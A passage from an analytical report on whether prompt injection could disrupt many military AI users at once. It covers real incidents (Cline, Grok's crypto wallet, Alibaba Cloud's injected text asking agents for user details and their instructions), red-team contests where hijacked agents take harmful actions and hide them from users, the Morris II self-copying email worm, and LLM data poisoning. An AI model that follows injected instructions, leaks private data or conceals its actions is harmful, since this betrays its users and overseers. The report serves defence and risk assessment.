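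Khan reported the flaw on 1 January and got no useful answer until he published it on 9 February. Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes but then deleted the wrong credential. On 17 February, someone used the credential that still worked to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line tool, which installed OpenClaw, a separate and legitimate AI agent, on users' computers. The altered version stayed available for about eight hours, according to Cline's own *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026). Cline now publishes without any long-lived credential.

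LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026), citing a security blog, reports about 4,000 downloads of the altered version. The number of people affected may be lower, because automated systems download software too. Rizwan calls the impact low because OpenClaw is harmless in itself and nobody took user data. Still, thousands of computers may have ended up with an agent that had broad access and that their owners had not asked for, and an attacker could have used the same credential to distribute destructive software.

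The thief very likely used prompt injection. Cline's account describes the flaw but doesn't say outright that the thief exploited it. Khan, writing before the altered release, called prompt injection the most obvious route. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* concludes with high confidence that an unknown GitHub user found Khan's public test project, copied the method and stole the credentials on 27 January. If so, the attack came within weeks of the researcher's demonstration.

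The clearest case with a measured financial loss occurred in May 2026 and involved Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on X, and Bankrbot, an agent that handles cryptocurrency. Bankrbot had automatically created a wallet for Grok. According to BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*, nobody at xAI managed the wallet, and only Grok's X account controlled it. So it seems that anyone who could get Grok to post the right words could spend the money.

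The attacker first gave the wallet a digital token that allowed it to make transfers, then sent Grok a message in Morse code. The two agents transferred three billion units of a cryptocurrency called DRB, worth between $150,000 and $200,000, according to the OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026). Bankr says it has recovered about 80% of the funds and that the rest is in dispute. The disputed share is worth about $30,000 on the lower estimate.

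**Alibaba Cloud, December 2026.** A programmer who posts as ZengLeiPro was using an AI agent with the Chinese company's official command-line tool when routine requests began to fail. Some replies contained a long block of English text addressed to the agent, with a request for the computer's login name, its public internet address, the programmer's email address, the location of the project's code, and the agent's task, instructions and tools.

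Alibaba Cloud admitted sending the text. According to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), the company said that very frequent requests from an agent had triggered a defence against automated abuse. It said it wanted to distinguish suspicious traffic from ordinary use and would use the details only for security. It promised to stop sending such countermeasures as prompts and to act only on conclusive evidence of misuse.

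The explanation is incomplete, because the programmer could produce the same reply with a single request as long as it carried the tool's exact identifier. Earlier heavy use may have affected the account, however. Another forum user could not reproduce the behaviour. There is no evidence that any agent handed over data, and Alibaba has not said whether it received any.

The text came from the genuine service over an authenticated connection, so a rule that accepted instructions only from known senders would have let it through. The case also shows that a large company can regard prompt injection as a normal security measure. Alibaba Cloud says it was protecting its servers, so the case is not evidence of Chinese espionage.

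### States that use chatbots and states that hijack them

People who claim that hostile states now use prompt injection usually cite Microsoft's 2025 digital defence report. The relevant passage, in Microsoft's *Governments and Policymakers Executive Summary* (2025), attributes its use only to "adversaries", which can also mean criminals. The passage does not name a state, describe an incident or give any figures.

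Microsoft is much more specific about states that use AI as a tool. According to Zhou (2025), it identified more than 200 pieces of AI-generated content from state adversaries in July 2025, over four times as many as in July 2024 and over ten times the number in July 2023. These figures are evidence about propaganda and deception, not hijacking.

Google's evidence is similar. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026), which covers the last quarter of 2025, describes attackers using AI for reconnaissance, social engineering and malicious software. Security Affairs names North Korea, Iran, China and Russia among the states involved. One North Korean group used Gemini to research its targets. By the May edition, Google was calling attackers' use of AI "industrial-scale".

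Google reported in February, however, that it had "not observed direct attacks on frontier models or generative AI products" by the skilled, usually state-backed groups it tracks, as quoted in TechNadu's *State-Backed Hackers Use Gemini AI for Cyberattacks Aimed at Cyber Espionage*. This is the most direct public evidence on hijacking, and it counts against the claim that states were already hijacking chatbots widely. But Google might never learn of a hostile email that a foreign ministry's assistant read on another company's platform, and it may not have counted such an email as an attack on an AI product.

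No confirmed prompt injection against a military system appears to be public. Defense News named none in November 2025, when the people it quoted warned of future attacks, but GenAI.mil had not yet opened. A military that found an injection would also have good reason to keep it secret.

### Why so few attacks are known

One explanation is that the warnings exaggerate the risk. Researchers have described the flaw publicly since 2022 and more than a billion people use AI, but the largest loss described here is a cryptocurrency theft of under $200,000, most of which was recovered. Proofpoint's account of criminals' incentives fits this explanation. Sending a person a false invoice is a proven way to make money, while an injection works only if the victim's agent has the right permissions and the victim does not notice.

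This argument is fairly strong for theft of money and vandalism, because victims notice an empty account or a deleted database. If criminals were often succeeding, more of those victims would probably have come forward. Google expects attacks to grow in number and sophistication as agents become more capable, so the argument could weaken quickly.

The known incidents are poor evidence about espionage because they came to light in ways a spy would avoid. The person who claimed the Amazon Q attack talked to journalists. The Cline thief published an altered program that anyone could inspect, and the Grok theft moved money on a public ledger. Alibaba's text appeared in an error message that a curious programmer read. A spy who copied a movement plan would leave the original in place, so the victim might not notice the theft.

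Companies do not always notice or disclose incidents promptly. Cline left Khan's warning unanswered for more than five weeks, then told him that it had revoked every credential when it had not. In *AWS Took its Time Disclosing Security Flaw in AI Coding Tool*, McLaughlin criticised Amazon for being slow to disclose the flaw in Amazon Q. Both cases involved public code that outsiders could examine, whereas nobody outside the Pentagon can examine the logs of GenAI.mil.

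If each successful theft of secrets had a 5% chance of becoming public, there would be about a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) that twenty thefts all stayed hidden. A public record with no thefts is therefore compatible with a fair number of successes, though it would be surprising after several hundred. The 5% is only illustrative, and the true figure could be far lower for a competent intelligence service.

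Armed forces could get better evidence than the public record offers by planting harmless instructions in their own documents and emails, counting how often their AI agents follow them, and checking whether any staff report it. If agents often followed the instructions and nobody noticed, the lack of known attacks would not be reassuring.

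## Could one attack disrupt many military users at once?

The known incidents were small. The worst of them emptied one cryptocurrency wallet or put a harmless program on a few thousand computers. For a single attack to disrupt many military users at once, four conditions would have to hold, at least roughly:

1. Many users depend on the same few models.
2. One attack text works on several of those models.
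3. The text reaches many users.
4. Its effects last, or spread from one user to another.

Meeting one condition well can make up for meeting another poorly. If everybody used the same model, the attacker would not need hostile text that worked on several models. The text also would not have to spread any further if thousands of agents read a page containing it in one morning.

### Attacks that work on several models

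The best evidence on the second condition comes from public contests that Gray Swan runs with the UK government's AI Security Institute. Contestants win money for making AI agents do things they should refuse to do. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a contest in spring 2025 that allowed direct attacks through the chat and instructions hidden in material the agent would read. Hidden instructions succeeded 27% of the time on average, compared with 6% for direct attacks. Many of the direct attacks were jailbreaks, because the contestant was playing the agent's own user.

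A second contest, in late 2025, covered only indirect injection. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that in most scenarios an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and then hid it in its answer to the user. In one scenario, the attack had to make the agent mark an email about an urgent deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

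| | Spring 2025 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Contestants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | About 272,000 |
| Successes | More than 62,000 | 8,648 |

Contestants successfully attacked every model in both contests. In the second, the share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

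Dziemian and colleagues then replayed 2,679 of the successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models. But none of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. One contestant's template, with small changes in wording, succeeded in 21 scenarios and on nine models. The spring contest had shown the same pattern, and *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* warns of "correlated failures" across different AI systems.

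The replays also show why an average success rate can mislead. Contestants beat the Claude and GPT models in only a small percentage of attempts, but when the researchers replayed the winning texts on the same models, they worked at least half the time. On a resistant model, most texts seem to fail almost always while a few usually succeed, and an attacker who has tested texts beforehand will send one that usually succeeds.

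These figures are a limited guide to military systems. The contestants could see the conversation and knew which action they had to trigger, so Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound for attacks made in a single turn. Newer models have since replaced those in the contest, and 16% of the replayed attacks worked on Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each replay also kept the original task and tools, so the contests are good evidence that one text can work against several models doing the same job. They are weaker evidence about thousands of agents doing different jobs, because even the most versatile template needed some rewording for each scenario.

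### How much military users have in common

Breaking Defense reports that everybody on GenAI.mil used Gemini until ChatGPT and Grok joined the platform, and that staff built their first 100,000 agents with a single Gemini tool. In *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, Vincent (2026) quotes an unnamed official who said the department wants to avoid being locked in to one vendor.

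Using three suppliers is safer than using one, though the contests suggest the gain is limited. Attacks that beat GPT-5, GPT-5.1 or Grok 4 worked more than 10% of the time on every other model except Opus 4.5. Claude models resisted attacks best in both contests. Vincent reports that GenAI.mil still lacks them, even though a federal judge ruled in August that the Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were illegal.

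A second supplier also helps after an attack. If the Pentagon had to switch Gemini off for a week, staff could use ChatGPT instead, unless they had built their daily work around agents that run only on Gemini.

The classified networks appear to have more variety. DefenseScoop (2026) lists eight companies with agreements to supply them: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. There are fewer independent models than companies, because Oracle mainly sells databases and computing capacity, and Microsoft and Amazon sell access to other companies' models as well as their own.

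The Department of War advertises that staff can connect their agents to various data sources and share them with their teams. TechRadar reported that the agents ran about 180,000 times a week in April, and that staff may use a popular agent thousands of times and a specialised one only occasionally. If an attacker got hostile text into the reference documents behind a popular agent, everyone who used it could be affected. Security officers should therefore worry more about the few most widely used agents than about the total number of agents.

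### How one text could reach many users

A web page is the most obvious way for one attack to reach many military users. The Department of War says that Gemini on GenAI.mil is "web-grounded against Google Search", meaning that the software looks up search results and gives them to the model to reduce errors. BGR reports that some service members dislike having this on by default because it could corrupt the answers. The search results could contain bad information, but they could also contain a prompt injection, since strangers wrote the text. If 500 people ask about the same new travel rule, the model may be given the same page for many of them.

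*The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) points out that one poisoned source can compromise every user whose software retrieves it. The attacker does no extra work for each additional victim. The hard part is getting a page into the results for questions that soldiers ask. Much of the work on GenAI.mil is memos and award paperwork, which should seldom need an outside page.

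Open-source intelligence, the study of publicly available material such as news reports and social media, is more exposed. Its analysts seek out the enemy's own publications, and analysts in several commands may follow the same ones. An enemy could put the text in its defence ministry's next press release and would not have to guess which page they will read. The text would reach far fewer people than a popular search result, but the analysts' summaries may go to commanders. The Pentagon has not published how many of these analysts use agents.

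### Why failures on a shared model arrive together

This example is invented, although staff had built about 100,000 agents by April. Suppose 2% of 100,000 agents, or 2,000, read a planted page. If the text on the page works 1% of the time, the attacker hijacks 20 agents. If it works 50% of the time, the attacker hijacks 1,000. Both rates could describe the same model, since the first is like an average over every text that attackers try and the second is like the rate for a text they have already tested.

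If each of the 2,000 agents independently had a 1% chance of being hijacked, a planted page would hijack 20 on average. The standard deviation would be √(2,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 4.4, so about 95% of planted pages would hijack between 11 and 29 agents. A security team would see small incidents regularly and could plan for them.

Agents that run on the same model and read the same text do not fail independently. Suppose 2,000 agents read each of 50 pages, and 49 of the pages hijack none of them while the fiftieth hijacks about half. The average success rate is 1%, or 20 agents per page, but the one page that works hijacks about 1,000. A team that had seen only the other 49 pages might conclude that its agents were safe.

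Dividing the agents equally among three models would reduce the number hijacked. If the text worked 50% of the time on one model and 10% on the other two, it would hijack about 467 agents instead of 1,000. The division would hardly help against a text as transferable as the ones that beat Opus 4.5.

The attack might still not disrupt many users at once. In April, staff used their agents about 25,000 times a day, so 2,000 readings of the page would equal 8% of a day's use. Unless everybody was looking up the page's subject, the readings would probably be spread over weeks, and somebody might notice the problem and block the page.

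### Text that copies itself

An injection that spreads from user to user would not need a popular page. Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024), in *Here Comes The AI Worm*, built one in a laboratory and called it Morris II, after a worm that spread across the internet in 1988. A worm is a program that copies itself from computer to computer. Morris II is a piece of text that does the same through email assistants:

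1. The attacker emails the text to one person, whose assistant stores it with the rest of the mailbox.
2. When that person later asks for help with a different email, the assistant searches the mailbox for related messages and may retrieve the hostile one.
3. The model follows the instructions. It adds private details from other emails to the draft, along with a full copy of the hostile text.
4. The person sends the email, and the recipient's assistant stores the copy.

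The researchers built an email assistant, ran it mainly on Gemini 1.5 Flash, and gave it 2,000 real emails from 20 employees of Enron, the bankrupt energy company. When the assistant consulted 20 stored emails at a time, about one in five of its replies and expanded drafts contained both the hostile text and some private data.

The assistant's chance of retrieving the hostile email depended heavily on how the email began. When the assistant consulted 70% of the mailbox, it found the email 77% of the time if the message opened with a paragraph about Enron and 20% of the time if it opened with general greetings. An attacker who knows what an organisation writes about therefore has an advantage. Once retrieved, the text was copied along a chain of employees, and it still worked more than 90% of the time up to the eleventh step and 40–80% of the time by the twentieth.

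A worm grows only if each infected user infects more than one other on average. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an infected officer sends ten emails with the assistant's help before anyone cleans the mailbox. If one in five carries the malicious text, the officer infects two others, and the number of new infections doubles at every step. If 60% of recipients have no vulnerable assistant or delete the strange message, the average falls to 0.8 and the outbreak dies out. Modest precautions could therefore stop a worm even if every assistant remained open to injection.

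People might well notice Morris II, because the stolen details appear in the draft. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could hide the instructions but not those details. They also built a detector that compares the model's input with its output, since a worm has to copy itself. It caught every worm in the main test and gave a false alarm about once in 66 emails, but they did not test it against adaptive attacks. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) concludes that the work shows such a worm is feasible but does not document one spreading through public email.

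More recent research is closer to real products. *AgentWorm* (2026) describes text that spread between agents on OpenClaw, the agent platform that the Cline thief installed on other people's computers. The text persisted where Morris II would have dropped out of the assistant's search results. In *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026), the text travelled through stored files and crossed three links between different agent platforms without any human action. Using different software may therefore not stop an attack from spreading, although these were also researchers' demonstrations.

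Brodt and colleagues, who include Nassi from the Morris II team, argue that injections have become a kind of malware, which they call "promptware". They divide an attack into seven stages: getting text into the model, jailbreaking it, exploring the system, persisting, receiving new orders, spreading, and doing the intended harm. They examined 36 incidents and studies from February 2023 to January 2026. None of the three cases from 2023 went through four or more stages, but seven of the 12 from 2024 did, as did 15 of the 21 later ones. No attack went through more than five. Attacks spread in none of the 2023 cases, three of the 2024 cases and eight of the later ones.

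This is evidence that attacks can do more than they could three years ago, but not that they reach more people, because a five-stage attack on a researcher's own account has no real victims. Brodt and colleagues also picked prominent cases, so part of the trend may reflect what researchers found interesting.

The number of military users an injection can affect depends partly on where it is stored. An injection saved in a chatbot's memory usually affects one user, but one in a shared document library can affect anyone in the unit whose search retrieves it.

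### What isolated networks prevent

The eight companies' agreements cover networks at the Pentagon's Impact Levels 6 and 7. Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) explains that Level 6 is for information classified up to secret. Level 7 is for more sensitive material. These networks' separation from the public internet prevents two of the worst outcomes, in which a hijacked agent sends files to an outside server or receives new orders from the attacker. According to Brodt and colleagues, an attacker can control the software remotely in this way only if it fetches text from the internet.

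Analysts themselves bring hostile text into isolated systems through captured documents and intercepted messages. A malicious-code scanner would not flag a sentence in plain English.

Isolating a network is a much better defence against theft than against disruption, because injected text can work without its author once it is inside. Morris II put private details into emails to the victim's own contacts and sent nothing back to the attacker, so it would need no outside connection. On a secret network, a similar worm could pass intelligence to colleagues who were not cleared to see it, and the Pentagon might have to take the mail system down to find every copy. An injection could also slant summaries or delete files that the agent has permission to change.

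Attackers who target a classified system are at a disadvantage because they can't see whether a planted document worked. They have to rely on tests run beforehand, whereas a spy who emails an ordinary office can see whether the chatbot replies and then revise the text.

### The comparison with NotPetya

The NotPetya worm is a precedent for the mass disruption that some people fear. In June 2017, attackers released it through a tampered update to a Ukrainian accounting program. The American and British governments identified the attackers as Russian military. The worm spread by itself through company networks and made computers unusable. Businesses around the world, many of which had nothing to do with the war in Ukraine, lost billions of dollars.

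Like NotPetya, a mass injection would exploit software that many organisations share and could spread well beyond its target, but it would work less reliably. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) explains that a conventional worm needs almost no resources to copy itself but can exploit only the flaws its makers chose in advance. On a computer with one of those flaws, it will normally work every time. An injection takes effect only if an agent reads it, may fail even then, and can do only what that agent has permission to do.

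Recovery would probably be quicker too. NotPetya's victims had to rebuild thousands of machines. If an injection were spreading through ChatGPT, OpenAI could filter the text for all its customers at once. The attacker could reword the injection, but would have to start the outbreak again.

The Cline incident is a closer parallel to NotPetya than a mass of misled chatbots would be, because NotPetya also began with a tampered update. If the Cline thief, who probably got in through an injection, had released a destructive worm, the injection would have provided only the initial access, and ordinary malware would have done the damage. Brodt and colleagues warn that an injection that makes an agent run code can start a separate, conventional attack. This seems the most likely way for prompt injection to cause harm on NotPetya's scale, and the remedy is to keep agents away from the systems that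 publish software.

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* also describes a worm that uses a language model to devise a new attack for each computer it targets. The researchers tested it on a closed virtual network. It would not be limited to a fixed list of flaws, so it might spread further than NotPetya did. But preventing prompt injection would not stop it, because it can break into computers whose users have no chatbot.

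### Public opinion and the Pravda network

The warning that adversaries will spread falsehoods through chatbots is about the public rather than military users, and mostly about methods other than prompt injection. The best-documented case is the Pravda network, a Moscow-based group of about 150 websites. It published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, mostly copied from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. Few people read the sites. The Decoder reports that one gets fewer than 1,000 visitors a day.

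The Pravda network's articles may be meant for machines to read. Researchers who studied the network call its method "LLM grooming". In *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, they write that others have since confirmed that some major chatbots cite the network's articles. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that it had tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that Pravda had spread. The chatbots repeated the false claims in about a third of their answers.

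NewsGuard asked only about stories it knew Pravda had promoted, so its result does not mean that a third of chatbots' answers about Russia are propaganda. The models it tested are now old. NewsGuard also measured what chatbots wrote, not whether it changed anyone's mind. On an obscure rumour, a chatbot may find Pravda's version simply because no reliable outlet has written about it. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) published an article on whether Russia is really succeeding or whether the alarm is a "moral panic".

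None of this is prompt injection, because the chatbot does not follow instructions from a stranger. If Pravda's articles enter a model's training data, the method is data poisoning. If a chatbot finds them through a search, as in NewsGuard's description quoted by Meduza (2025), it has done what its user asked but relied on a bad source. A model that never followed injected instructions could still repeat Pravda's claims unless it were better at assessing sources.

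Pravda provides some evidence about reach, the third condition, by showing that a propaganda network can get its text to several companies' chatbots at the same time. The published accounts describe false claims on its sites, not hidden instructions, but the same pages could carry both.

### A test that would settle the question

The contests will keep producing better figures on whether attacks work. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from Reflection, one of the Pentagon's eight suppliers, says Gray Swan repeated the indirect injection contest several times up to August 2026. A new three-week contest tests agents together with the software that companies run them on. However, in the earlier contests, people placed their text directly in front of the agent, so the results could not be used to estimate how many agents would have come across it on their own.

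The Pentagon could measure how many users one attack could disrupt by having outside testers plant texts containing harmless instructions in a copy of GenAI.mil. The copy should include the agents staff use, with their actual permissions. The testers would count how many agents read each text and how many followed its instructions. They should publish the result for the most effective text on each model as well as the average, and report whether the same text worked on all three models. To measure spread, they could let a text copy itself among test mailboxes and count how many new mailboxes each infected one reached.

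They should also switch off one model for a day without warning staff, and record which work stopped and how long people took to find another way to do it. That would show how much disruption a shutdown adds to what the injection itself causes.

If the most effective malicious text hijacked only a few agents, and each infected mailbox infected fewer than one other on average, a single attack would be unlikely to disrupt many users on the present system. If one text hijacked half the agents that read it on all three models, and nobody noticed for days, the Pentagon would have good reason to cut its agents' permissions before adding more agents. In either case, the test would need repeating whenever a supplier changed its model, which under the Pentagon's rules could happen within 30 days of each new release.
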